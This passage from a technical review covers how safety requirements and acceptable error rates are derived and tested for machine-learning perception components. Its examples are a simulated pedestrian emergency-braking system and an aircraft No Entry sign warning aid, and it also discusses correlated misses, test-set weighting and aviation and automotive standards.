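| Cautious | 1,000 | 20,000 | 0.021 | 0.1 |

By failure probability, the cautious detector is the worst of the three. To compare them by harm, let c(x) be the harm that an error on input x causes on average:

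H = Σ c(x) 1_f(x) Pr(x)

This is the generalization error with harm as the loss. If a miss counts 100 and a false alarm 1, the detector that misses half the pedestrians has an expected loss of 0.5, and the cautious one 0.12. The cautious detector has the lower expected loss whenever a miss counts more than five times as much as a false alarm.

*Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (Kaindl and Kramer, 2020) starts from the standard definition of risk, which combines the severity of harm with its probability, and proposes separate limits on the false negative and false positive rates. Together, these limits imply how many false positives are worth accepting to avoid one false negative, though the engineer doesn't have to state that number.

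SMIRK is an emergency braking system that a Swedish research project built and tested entirely in a simulator. According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), its designers considered a pedestrian likely to die if the system missed them, though the driver could still brake. Braking for a "ghost", an object that is not a pedestrian, could also kill, and the driver would have no chance to counteract it. The designers therefore allowed misses in up to 7 per cent of images but false positives in only 0.1 per cent.

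A check that rejects images unlike the training data was added to meet the stricter limit. In an independent test on pedestrians within 80 metres, it cut false positives from 330 to 23 but raised misses from 210 to 2,972, which is nine new misses for every false positive removed. The trade-off was even worse than this ratio because about half of the 330 false positives were children whom the detector had found but outlined inaccurately, so braking for them would have been right.

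How much harm an error does also depends on the rest of the car. *Safe AI* (2022) separates the probability that perception violates its specification from the probability that the system is unsafe when that happens. When a radar or an attentive driver lowers the second probability, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) lets engineers relax the requirements on the learned component. A correct detection may also come too late. SMIRK braked in all 25 of its planned pedestrian scenarios but still hit the pedestrian in two, both of which began with the person at most 20 metres away.

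### Frames, pedestrians and hours

A miss probability can be measured per frame, where each trial is one image, or per pedestrian, where each trial is a whole encounter. A figure per hour is the expected number of missed pedestrians in an hour of driving. A frame-by-frame test does not provide enough information to convert between these measures.

At 10 frames a second, the million frames last about 28 hours. If each pedestrian stays in view for 4 seconds, or 40 frames, the 10,000 pedestrian frames show 250 people, about 9 an hour. If the 5,000 misses fall on every other frame of every encounter, the detector still detects each person within a fifth of a second. If they instead fall on all the frames of 125 people, it misses half of the pedestrians entirely, about 4.5 an hour. Both detectors have a failure probability of 0.005 per frame and a miss probability of 0.5 per pedestrian frame.

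To convert a miss rate per frame into one per pedestrian, an engineer needs to know how long encounters last, how misses cluster within them, and how many missed frames the braking system can tolerate. Converting that into misses per hour also requires the number of encounters per hour. To estimate accidents per hour, the engineer also needs the share of those pedestrians who are on a collision course and the probability that the driver fails to react.

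The clustering of misses is the hardest of these to guess. Successive images show the same person in the same light, so misses tend to occur together. If each miss were independent with probability 0.5, the chance of missing all 40 frames would be 0.5⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. In the independent test of SMIRK, the detector without the extra check missed 0.14 per cent of pedestrian images within 80 metres. If those misses were independent, about 0.002 per cent of five-image sequences would contain two or more. The actual share was 0.13 per cent, about 70 times as high.

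What counts as a trial also depends on when the car runs the detector. A limit of 0.1 per cent per image, applied to continuous video at 10 frames a second, would permit 36 false positives an hour. SMIRK runs its detector only when the radar has found an object that the car would hit within 4 seconds, so the number per hour depends on how often that happens.

### A guarantee that holds under assumptions

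*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, by Simon Burton of the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, combines the restriction to relevant inputs with a more flexible idea of error. It uses a safety contract, a form that Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019) introduced. Under the contract, whenever an input i satisfies the assumptions A, the output of the model M must satisfy the guarantee G. For example, the assumptions might be daylight and a pedestrian within 50 metres, and the guarantee that the model locates the person to within 20 centimetres.

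No one can prove this for every input, so Burton replaces it with a condition on probabilities:

Σ_A(i) and G(i, M(i)) P(i) / Σ_A(i) P(i) ≥ AC

P(i) is the probability of input i within the operational design domain, the conditions under which the car is meant to drive. The lower sum covers all inputs that satisfy the assumptions, and the upper sum covers those for which the model also satisfies the guarantee. Their ratio is the probability that the model satisfies the guarantee, given that the assumptions hold. AC, the acceptance criterion, is the lowest tolerable value of that probability. One minus the ratio is a conditional failure probability, where failure means violating the guarantee.

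Burton's guarantee for pedestrian recognition is that the detection rate and position error are good enough to avoid a collision, for each pedestrian within a critical range and over any sequence of N images. An input i is then a sequence rather than a single frame, which accounts for clustering if the value of N can be justified.

The condition places no limit on failures where the assumptions do not hold. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 pedestrian frames satisfy the assumptions, and the detector meets its guarantee on 7,920 of these, a ratio of 0.99. If it fails on all of the other 2,000 frames, the ratio is still 0.99, although the detector fails on about 21 per cent of pedestrian frames overall. Narrower assumptions make the condition easier to meet, so the safety argument also has to show that the car stays within them. Burton acknowledges this but does not address it.

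### What equal counting loses

Since P(i) can never be fully known for automated driving, Burton instead gives every recorded input equal weight and calculates what proportion of those that satisfy the assumptions break the guarantee.

A miss rate measured on a test set weights each condition by its share of the recordings rather than by how often it occurs on the road. Suppose a detector misses 2 per cent of pedestrians by day and 20 per cent by night. If the testers record equal numbers of each, they measure a miss rate of 11 per cent. The true rate is 3.8 per cent for a car that meets 10 per cent of its pedestrians at night, and 16.4 per cent for one that meets 80 per cent of them at night. Any condition that the testers did not record has no effect on the measured rate.

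Choosing test inputs that match the road is hard to combine with Burton's other aim of choosing inputs that are good at revealing failures, which means seeking out rare and difficult cases. The more of these a test contains, the less its unweighted proportion of failures resembles the failure rate in traffic. The right proportions are also debatable, as the data for SMIRK show. People under 20 make up 23 per cent of Sweden's population, 27 per cent of those in vehicle-pedestrian collisions, and 12 per cent of those in the deadly ones. The designers modelled their data on deadly accidents, which gave children a share of 12.5 per cent, but a third of the images in the independent test showed a child.

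Testers can avoid much of the problem by estimating a miss probability for each condition and weighting the results by how often each condition occurs. They then need to know how often it is foggy, but not how often each possible image of fog occurs. Kaindl and Kramer likewise suggest different distributions for different settings, such as a Californian highway and an old Italian city. Testers can measure the effect of a wrong distribution only with new data, as in tests on re-collected images.

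### Doubt about the estimate

Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, describe the remaining doubt as not knowing how much the estimated failure rate differs from the rate in operation. They classify this doubt on a four-level scale from the economist Sheila Dow. Level 1 is randomness in the world. Level 2 is statistical uncertainty, which a confidence interval expresses. Level 3 is doubt about whether the evidence is complete and relevant, and level 4 is doubt about whether anyone understands the structure that produces the outcomes. They consider the difference between the two rates most sensitive to levels 3 and 4.

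Later work from the same institute uses subjective logic, a calculus that states explicitly how much of a judgement lacks evidence. An opinion on a claim divides a total of 1 into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. With r successes and s failures, and the usual setting for a yes-or-no claim, these are

b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2)

The expected probability of success is b + a·u, where the base rate a is the probability assumed before any evidence. With a = 0.5, this equals (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), the mean of the Bayesian posterior under a uniform prior from 0 to 1. The numbers therefore contain no more information than that posterior, but they show the shortage of evidence as a separate quantity, which engineers can carry through a longer argument.

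In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) applied the method to a YOLOv12-family object detector they had trained on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 annotated driving images. Each labelled person was one trial, and the success probability was the recall, which is 1 minus the miss probability.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Uncertainty | Expected recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.0001 | 0.653 |
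| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.0005 | 0.650 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.005 | 0.581 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.083 | 0.250 |

For fog at dawn or dusk, b = 5/24 ≈ 0.208, d = 17/24 ≈ 0.708 and u = 2/24 ≈ 0.083, so the expected recall is 0.208 + 0.5 × 0.083 ≈ 0.25. This low recall barely affects the pooled figure of 0.653 because only 22 of the 24,650 people appear in such conditions. Changing the base rate from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the expected recall in fog from 0.217 to 0.283 but hardly changes it for clear days.

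The data for fog at dawn or dusk point to a weak detector as well as a small sample, but Herd and colleagues treat it as a case where recall looks adequate and the evidence is thin. If the true recall were 0.65, a detector would find five or fewer of 22 people less than once in 10,000 such tests. This calculation assumes 22 independent trials, and people in the same image may not be independent.

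They also combine the situations into one overall opinion, weighting each by how often it occurs. Its expected recall is again 0.653, because the weights come from the same images as the pooled count, but its uncertainty is about 21 times as high. The separate estimates are more useful when the weights change. If a tenth of the people a car meets appeared in fog at dawn or dusk and the rest on clear days, the expected recall would be 0.61. That figure would still not be a collision risk, because a person on a distant pavement counts the same as one in front of the car.

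The uncertainty u depends only on the number of trials, so it covers level 2 of Dow's scale but not level 3. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, for example, Herd and Heinemann (2026) calculate an uncertainty of 0.0008 for a traffic cone detector from 2,334 hits and 106 misses. They then raise it by hand because they doubt the quality of the data. Such a correction is honest, but its size is a matter of judgement.

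### What the standards require

The acceptance criterion comes from ISO 21448, the standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the function itself isn't good enough for some condition on the road. According to Burton and Herd, the standard requires developers to define acceptance criteria for each safety goal, such as an acceptable accident rate. Developers then set validation targets, which are measurable values that support the claim that the system meets the criteria.

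The standard also emphasises hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of yet. *PCICF* (2025), on classifying pedestrian crossings, cites the standard's example of a person on a skateboard. A detector may ignore this person because its training data contained only people moving at walking speed. A failure probability measured on familiar scenarios would not include that error.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adds AI-specific guidance on deriving safety requirements, data quality and completeness, system architecture, testing, and the evidence for a safety argument. According to *PCICF*, the document mentions diversity of size, age and pose for pedestrian data. It concentrates on machine learning but does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks.

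The document is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can issue before a full international standard exists. On 10 February 2026, ISO moved it to stage 90.92, which means it is due for revision. ISO has also registered a project for the first part of a planned ISO 8800 series. That part will define the vocabulary for the others.

### Requirements in published safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One example requirement in the AMLAS guidance on safety cases is that, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. This requirement specifies the distance and the place but not a probability.

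The designers of SMIRK supplied numbers. They adapted their requirements from Gauerhof, Hawkins and Picardi (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, and restricted them to clear daylight on rural roads, speeds up to 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian. The detector must:

- identify pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93 per cent;
- keep its false negative rate within 50 metres at or below 7 per cent;
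- produce false positives in at most 0.1 per cent of images within 80 metres;
- miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in no more than one of five consecutive images, in 99 per cent of such sequences;
- place the pedestrian within 50 centimetres of the true position.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* reports that the complete detector, with its extra check, met all the requirements on the independent test data. However, 2.3 per cent of the five-image sequences had two or more misses. This exceeds the 1 per cent that the written requirement permits, but the test accepted up to 3 per cent.

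The false negative rate has a similar problem. The designers divided the number of images with a missed pedestrian by the number of all images within 50 metres, including those without a pedestrian, and got 3.2 per cent. Dividing only by the images that contain a pedestrian gives 3.4 per cent. The difference is small because about 97 per cent of the test images contain one. But in the million frames, only 1 per cent contain a pedestrian. If a detector missed the pedestrians in half of those, the designers' calculation would give 0.5 per cent, well below the limit of 7 per cent.

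SMIRK's overall results obscure weaknesses on some subsets of the data. It missed 22 per cent of pedestrians who were partly outside the picture, but such pedestrians appeared in only 1,031 of more than 200,000 test images. It found 99.4 per cent of children within 80 metres but only 76 per cent of those farther away, where the requirements do not apply.

The justification for these limits is weak. The designers took the figure of 93 per cent from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked that SMIRK could achieve it. They based the limits on false negatives and false positives on ideas in earlier research rather than calculating them from an acceptable accident rate. Pai finds that published work on pedestrian detection generally explains little about how such values follow from safety objectives. The study of the aircraft braking aid aims to supply that step.

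## An aircraft braking aid: from a safety objective to a required error rate

Airports use No Entry signs to mark areas that aircraft must keep out of. A crew that overlooks one may taxi the wrong way along a one-way taxiway or turn onto a road. Pai starts from the safety objective for the whole warning function and calculates how well a neural network must recognise these signs to warn a crew in time.

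The example is an aircraft emergency braking system from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* by Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024). The system can warn the crew or apply the brakes. Pai analyses only the warning, and changes the design and the safety assessment in a few places.

### From the camera to the warning

The warning takes four steps:

1. A forward-facing camera films the scene ahead, and a pre-processing stage turns the video into images of the kind used in training.
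2. A deep convolutional network gives one output per image, either a detection of a No Entry sign or no detection.
3. A confirmation stage counts the detections among 12 successive outputs. If there are enough of them, in any order, it confirms a sign.
4. A controller receives the confirmation and sends an alert through the flight warning system in the cockpit.

Pai groups the pre-processing, the network and the confirmation stage into one learned component. The network can therefore miss a sign in several images without the component failing.

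The number 12 depends on how fast the aircraft taxis and how quickly it can stop. The study assumes a top taxiing speed of 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), a pilot reaction time of 3 seconds and a maximum deceleration of 6 metres per second squared. The system has to detect signs from at most 85 metres away. At top speed the aircraft covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 metres while it brakes. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection, which is enough time for 12 images at about 10 images a second.

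### Dividing the safety objective

Aviation engineers begin a safety assessment by listing failure conditions, which are states that could harm the aircraft or the people in it, and rating how severe each would be. Dmitriev and colleagues rated a lost or malfunctioning alert as "minor". A minor failure condition slightly reduces safety margins or slightly increases the crew's workload, and its safety objective is 10⁻³ per flight hour. The rating is mild because the pilots' lookout is the main protection, and the alert helps only if they are distracted.

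The next step is a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event down to the failures that could cause it. The top event in Pai's tree is a malfunctioning alert, which can mean an alert without a sign or a sign without an alert. Dmitriev's group had treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function. Pai corrects this, because the network can fail to detect a sign even when all the equipment is available.

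The lower levels of the tree contain malfunctions of the flight warning system, the controller and the learned component. The tree includes random hardware failures but, following the recommended practice, leaves out errors in conventional software. The practice allows only hardware failures at the bottom of a tree, so it would exclude the learned component too. Pai includes the component anyway, arguing that a static network has a failure probability, as defined at the start, that can be used in the calculation like any other.

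The system has a single channel, so the failure of any one part disables it. When failures are rare and independent, the probability that at least one part fails is close to the sum of their individual failure probabilities. Engineers can therefore divide the objective among the parts.

| Step | Highest acceptable probability | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Objective for the alert | 10⁻³ | per flight hour |
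| The same objective over a 4-hour flight | 4 × 10⁻³ | per flight |
| Share of the learned component | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | per flight |
| Share for each of two signs | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | per sign |

The study assumes an average flight of four hours with two No Entry signs. Over four hours, the objective of 10⁻³ per hour becomes 4 × 10⁻³. The learned component's share is a tenth of that, or 4 × 10⁻⁴. Halving this share gives 2 × 10⁻⁴, the target for the rest of the derivation.

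Pai gives the units of this last figure inconsistently, as "per flight" in one place and "per taxi operation" in another. The halving makes sense only if the figure applies to a single sign, since two signs with a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ each add up to the 4 × 10⁻⁴ allowed per flight. "Per taxi operation" is equivalent to "per sign" if an aircraft passes one sign on its way to the runway and one on its way back. If 2 × 10⁻⁴ were the limit per flight, each sign could have only 10⁻⁴, and the network would have to be somewhat better.

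### Seven misses in twelve images

The learned component fails when a sign is present and the confirmation stage does not confirm it. If confirmation takes 6 detections, this happens when the network misses the sign in 7 or more of the 12 images. Let p be the miss probability for one image. Pai treats the 12 outputs as a Bernoulli process, so that the number of misses has a binomial distribution:

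Pr(no confirmation) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

where the sum runs over i from 7 to 12. The factor C(12, i) is the number of ways in which i misses can fall among 12 images. For p = 0.1, the first term is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. The term for 8 misses adds about 0.3 × 10⁻⁵ and the others almost nothing, which gives a total of 5.0 × 10⁻⁵. This is a quarter of the target. For p = 0.124, the total is 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, so this miss probability just meets the target.

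The result depends on how many detections the confirmation stage requires. The table gives the outcome of the same formula for four rules.

| Detections needed | Misses that prevent confirmation | Highest p that meets the target | Pr(no confirmation) if p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 0.083 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 6 | 7 | 0.124 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5 | 8 | 0.173 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 12 | 0.49 | 10⁻¹² |

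Pai considers the rules with 5, 6 and 7 detections and reads a range for p of about 0.087 to 0.177 from a graph. The exact range is slightly lower, from 0.083 to 0.173, but this doesn't affect Pai's choice of 6 detections and a miss probability of 0.1. These values would also meet the stricter reading of the units, since a target of 10⁻⁴ per sign allows p up to about 0.111.

A network that misses one sign image in ten can thus meet a target of two failures in ten thousand. The largest term of the sum contains the seventh power of p, so halving p from 0.1 to 0.05 makes a failed confirmation about a hundred times less likely. An objective a hundred times stricter would only require reducing the network's miss probability from 0.124 to about 0.06.

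All of this assumes that the network's misses are independent. If the network missed each sign either in all 12 images or in none, a miss probability of 0.1 per image would leave one sign in ten without a warning.

### The resulting requirements

Pai writes ten requirements, several of which express the same limit in two ways. In plain words:

- The learned component fails to confirm a sign with a probability below 2 × 10⁻⁴, so it confirms one with a probability of at least 0.9998.
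- The confirmation stage confirms a sign if at least 6 of the 12 images show a detection, and does not confirm it if there are 7 or more misses.
- The network misses a sign in an image with a probability of at most 0.1.
- The share of misses in a set of 12 images does not exceed 0.187.
- The generalization error of the network is at most 0.124.
- On test data, the false negative rate is at most 0.1, so the recall is at least 0.9.

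The generalization error here covers only images that contain a No Entry sign, so it is the probability that the network misses a sign. As with the pedestrian detector, counting errors over all images would give a much lower number.

The generalization error here is the miss probability, so the limits of 0.1 and 0.124 apply to the same quantity. Taken literally, the 0.1 limit makes the 0.124 limit redundant. The two are consistent if 0.1 is the highest acceptable share of misses in a test and 0.124 is the highest acceptable true miss probability. The gap between them then allows for the difference between a test result and the true value, and Pai uses it this way to calculate the size of the test set.

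The limit of 0.187 is harder to justify. Pai obtains it by adding one standard deviation to the average number of misses and dividing by 12. With p = 0.1, the average is 1.2 misses and the standard deviation is about 1.04, which gives 2.24/12, or 0.187. A set with 3 misses exceeds this limit, although the confirmation stage allows 6. A network with a miss probability of exactly 0.1 would have 3 or more misses in about 11 per cent of sets. The limit could serve as a warning that the network is performing worse than expected, but if it applied to every set, a network that meets the other requirements would regularly exceed it.

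### The earlier figures from Dmitriev and colleagues

For the same system, Dmitriev and colleagues required only 5 detections and allowed a miss probability of up to 0.19 per image. According to Pai, they used a Poisson distribution with little justification and acknowledged that a binomial distribution would be more precise.

We can check their choice of 5 required detections and a miss probability of p = 0.19 with the binomial formula. The component fails if it misses 8 or more times, which has a probability of about 4.0 × 10⁻⁴. This is twice the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign. It equals the component's share for a whole flight, so their choice would be acceptable if an aircraft met one sign per flight instead of two. For two signs, the highest acceptable miss probability with 5 required detections is 0.173.

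The Poisson distribution alone does not explain the more generous figure, because a Poisson distribution with the same mean as the binomial would have led to a stricter limit on the network. It describes counts without an upper limit, whereas a set of 12 images can contain at most 12 misses. With p = 0.19, the mean is 2.28 misses, and the Poisson probability of 8 or more is about 0.0025, six times the binomial result.

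Under the earlier study's figures, a developer could use a network that misses almost one sign image in five, but under Pai's it could miss only one in ten. The more exact binomial model does not explain all of this difference, because part of it is a safety margin (0.1 is well below the limit of 0.124) and part comes from requiring 6 detections instead of 5.

### False alarms and other omissions

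The derivation covers only situations in which a No Entry sign is present, so it sets no limit on false alarms. On this criterion alone, the best rule would be to confirm a sign after a single detection. A network could then miss 49 per cent of sign images and still meet the target (last row of the table). But if the same network wrongly reported a sign in 1 per cent of images without one, about one in nine sets of 12 such images would cause a false alert.

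Requiring 6 detections protects against isolated false positives, but the chance of a false alert still grows with the number of images the camera takes when there is no sign. Suppose an aircraft taxis for ten minutes without passing a No Entry sign. At 10 images a second, the camera takes 6,000 images, or 500 separate sets of 12. If the network wrongly reported a sign in 10 per cent of images, independently each time, the chance of at least one false alert would be about 24 per cent. To keep that chance below 2 × 10⁻⁴, the false positive rate would have to be below about 3 per cent. An error rate that is low enough for misses can therefore be far too high for false positives, much as in the pedestrian example.

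In the fault tree, missed signs and false alarms belong to the same malfunction of the learned component. Pai gives the whole budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴ to missed signs, which leaves nothing for false alarms, and acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic. To fix this, Pai proposes extending the binomial model, which allows two outcomes per image, to a multinomial model, which allows several.

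Some of the assumptions also remove difficulties that a real aircraft would face: the camera works, is properly calibrated and does not shake loose; no data are corrupted on the way to the cockpit; and the scene contains no other sign or object that resembles a No Entry sign. The last is the least realistic, because airports have many signs and the network has to tell them apart.

Robustness is missing too. In machine learning, this usually means that a model still gives the right output when its input is slightly disturbed or abnormal. Researchers tend to measure it separately from performance on ordinary inputs. Pai would rather count both kinds of failure in one probability, arguing that a failure on an abnormal input shows that engineers defined the operational design domain and its input distribution too narrowly. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, likewise treats poor robustness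 as a fault in the requirements.

In practice, this would mean splitting the generalization error into two parts:

R = R_robustness + R_ordinary

The first part covers failures caused by a lack of robustness, and the second covers the remaining failures. The two parts must add up to no more than 0.124. The failure probability is defined as a sum over all inputs, so it can always be divided into sums over two groups of inputs. However, engineers then need to know how often abnormal inputs occur, and they have the least data on those inputs. Pai leaves the details to later work.

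### Why hardware gets numbers and software gets levels

In conventional aircraft systems, engineers pass safety objectives down to individual pieces of hardware and later check that they are met. They do not do this for software or for the programmed parts of hardware, such as logic chips. A hardware part can break at random, and its maker can measure how often that happens. A programming mistake is present from the start, and engineers follow aviation standards to prevent or remove it through careful development.

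The standards therefore assign software a development assurance level instead of a failure probability. Level A applies where a failure could be catastrophic, and level D where it would be minor. A higher level requires more thorough reviews, tests and documentation. The level and the safety objective both depend on how severe a failure would be, so a function with a high level also has a strict objective.

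The assurance level a learned component needs depends on what the aircraft uses it for. *Runway Sign Classifier*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, proposes level D for a network that recognises airport signs if it only informs the pilots, level C if it triggers cockpit warnings or automatic braking, and level A or B if the aircraft taxis by itself. Level C for warnings is stricter than the "minor" rating in the later braking study would suggest, although both papers concern a network that reads signs. A stricter rating would lower the required error rate, so the rating deserves as much scrutiny as the binomial formula.

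To reach level C, the group used two networks of different designs. Different people developed the two networks, one trained on images from the flight simulator FlightGear and the other on images from X-Plane. A monitor compares the two outputs and blocks them if the sign types differ or the outlines of the sign overlap too little. Established practice allows each network in such an arrangement to stay at level D.

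The monitor protects against wrong outputs but cannot recover a sign that one network has missed. Dmitriev and colleagues chose the overlap threshold so that the system would be available more than 95 per cent of the time. For a system meant to warn of No Entry signs, every blocked detection would count as a miss. The monitor also cannot help when both networks fail on the same difficult image, the problem Eckhardt and Lee identified in redundant programs.

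Pai expects the rules to give a learned component both a development assurance level, as software has, and a safety objective, as hardware has. Its developers would then have to connect the objective to measurable properties of the network, such as its recall.

### What EASA asks for

In March 2024, EASA published the second issue of its concept paper, which gives guidance on machine learning. According to *AI Safety* (2025), a paper from the European Rotorcraft Forum, EASA asks applicants to specify a link between a model's performance metrics and the safety assessment. Pai objects that the guidance does not explain how to derive a valid requirement from an allocated objective, or which metrics and values are suitable.

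Researchers have begun to propose such links. *AI Safety* connects the metrics of a binary classifier to its failure modes, so engineers can set limits on the metrics before development starts. Dalla Corte (2026), in *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a thesis written with the helicopter maker Leonardo, covers networks that output a number instead of a label. The thesis's main metric is the exceedance rate, the share of outputs with an error above a set threshold. If an error above the threshold counts as a failure, the exceedance rate estimates the failure probability. The thesis lists a failure probability per flight hour among future developments, and Dalla Corte writes that it is still unclear which methods are both strict enough for aviation and practical to apply.

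Binding European rules are still being prepared. On 10 November 2025, EASA published a first proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, covering AI that assists people or works with them. It responds to the European Union's AI Act, which leaves most of the detail for civil aviation to the aviation rules (Mondaq, *EU AI Act News*, 2026). Comments closed in March 2026, but EASA had not yet responded to them in September (AVweb, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation (Unmanned Airspace, *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*).

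EASA (2026) opened a third issue of its concept paper for comment until 12 August. The new issue extends the guidance to systems that operate with little or no human involvement and to further techniques such as reinforcement learning. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system performs safely and reliably within its declared operational domain, and for a clear link between that evidence and the safety assessment. It also asks how developers chose and labelled their data, and how operators will notice when performance declines or the inputs change. The conference paper gives no numerical limits and no formula for deriving them.

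In some cases, manufacturers can proceed before the rules are final. EASA says it already applies its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements for a particular product where the general rules do not fit.

### The joint standard and the FAA

The joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE has been working on its standard for learned models (ARP6983 at SAE, ED-324 at EUROCAE) since 2019. The standard's first edition covers models like the sign detector. According to Pai, the committee wants regulators to accept the standard as a way of showing compliance with their rules. Parts of Pai's work on the braking aid have informed the committee.

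EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft of the standard from 1 August to mid-September 2025. In August 2025, the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The committee's own page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, has since moved the date to 31 December 2026 and still lists the document as a draft. Two companion reports, one with supporting information and one with use cases, are due at the end of June 2027.

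In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is still developing its guidance, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reported in July 2026. One option under consideration at the FAA and NASA is a more general test called the Overarching Properties. A developer has to show three things:

- Intent: the description of what the system should do matches what its users need.
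- Correctness: the finished system does what the description requires.
- Innocuity: anything else in the system causes no unacceptable harm.

In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a study sponsored by the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) tried this approach on a hypothetical system that uses camera images to keep an aircraft on the runway centre line after touchdown. They placed the system at level A, three levels above a system whose failure would be minor. They argue that engineers must connect properties of the network, such as its accuracy and training data, to the hazards of the whole aircraft, because studying the network in isolation is not enough. The report is research and does not represent FAA policy.

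## Testing the aircraft requirement: correlated images and the size of the test set

The requirements for the braking aid allow the network to miss a No Entry sign in one image out of ten. Pai derived this limit by treating the 12 images of a sign as independent trials. But successive images of a sign are as similar to each other as successive images of a pedestrian, so misses tend to occur together. A network can therefore meet the per-image limit and still fall far short of the safety objective.

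### Two networks that miss one image in ten

An approach is one passage of an aircraft towards one sign. The confirmation stage needs 6 detections among the 12 images of an approach, and its target is to fail on at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of approaches.

In the extreme case, a network misses every image on 10 per cent of approaches and none on the rest. Its average miss rate per image is 0.1, as required, but it fails 500 times as often as the target allows.

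A less extreme network misses 60 per cent of images on 1 per cent of approaches (the hard ones) and about 9.5 per cent of images on the others. Its average miss rate is also 0.1, because 0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.095 ≈ 0.1. Within each approach, its misses are independent. On a hard approach, the binomial formula gives a probability of 0.665 for 7 or more misses, so hard approaches contribute 0.01 × 0.665 = 0.00665 to the failure probability. The other approaches add about 0.00004. The component therefore fails on about 0.67 per cent of approaches, about 33 times the target.

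The misses of this second network are only weakly correlated. The correlation ρ between misses on two images of the same approach is the variance of the miss probability across approaches, divided by 0.1 × 0.9. The variance is about 0.0025, so ρ is about 0.028. An engineer might well dismiss a correlation this low.

The table shows how the failure probability grows with ρ in a beta-binomial model. Each approach has its own miss probability, drawn from a beta distribution with a mean of 0.1. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses this model for repeated judgements by a language model.

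| Correlation between misses | Pr(no confirmation) | Multiple of the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.9 |
| 0.028 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.8 |
| 0.1 | 8.1 × 10⁻³ | 41 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 500 |

A correlation of 0.01 uses up nearly all the margin between the design value of 0.1 and the limit of 0.124. The shape of the distribution also affects how often the network fails. At a correlation of 0.028, the network for which 1 per cent of approaches are hard fails about nine times as often as the beta-binomial model predicts, although both have the same average.

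If we don't assume that misses are independent, the average miss rate gives only a weak guarantee. The expected number of misses per approach is 12p, where p is the miss probability per image, so by Markov's inequality the probability of 7 or more misses is at most 12p/7. For p = 0.1, this bound is 0.17. A network would reach it by missing exactly 7 images on 17 per cent of approaches and none on the rest. The average alone would guarantee the target only if p were below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, or one image in 8,600.

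The limit per image is not strictly necessary either. A network that missed exactly 6 of the 12 images on every approach would have a miss probability of 0.5 per image, yet it would confirm every sign. Nobody expects a real network to be this regular, but the example shows that confirmation depends on the number of misses in each approach.

### Models of clustered errors

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) is a joint report by engineers at EASA and the Swiss avionics company Daedalean on a camera system that detects other aircraft. It distinguishes two kinds of error on successive frames. Some errors are isolated, and changing a single pixel might correct them. Others come from conditions that are harder or that the training data covered poorly, and in those conditions an error on one frame makes an error on the next more likely.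 The report recommends measuring average errors separately for different parts of the operating conditions, because a good overall average can hide poor performance in one part.

Software that tracks objects through a video can bridge isolated misses. *Albireo* (2026), which describes a video detection system for small devices, calls them "detector flicker". The system keeps a recently confirmed object for up to two consecutive missed frames. Windows of 5 or 8 frames made it less accurate because outlines stayed on the screen after the object had moved. Tracking software can therefore still lose an object during a longer run of misses. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker loses a stopped car after 9 consecutive misses, and 5 more misses lead to a crash.

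One simple model of such runs is a chain in which each outcome depends on the one before it. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) use a version from the statistician Jerome Klotz to study software tests. It has two parameters, the failure probability x and the probability λ that a failure is followed by another failure. A failure follows a success with probability (1 − λ)x/(1 − x), which keeps the overall failure probability at x. If λ = x, the trials are independent.

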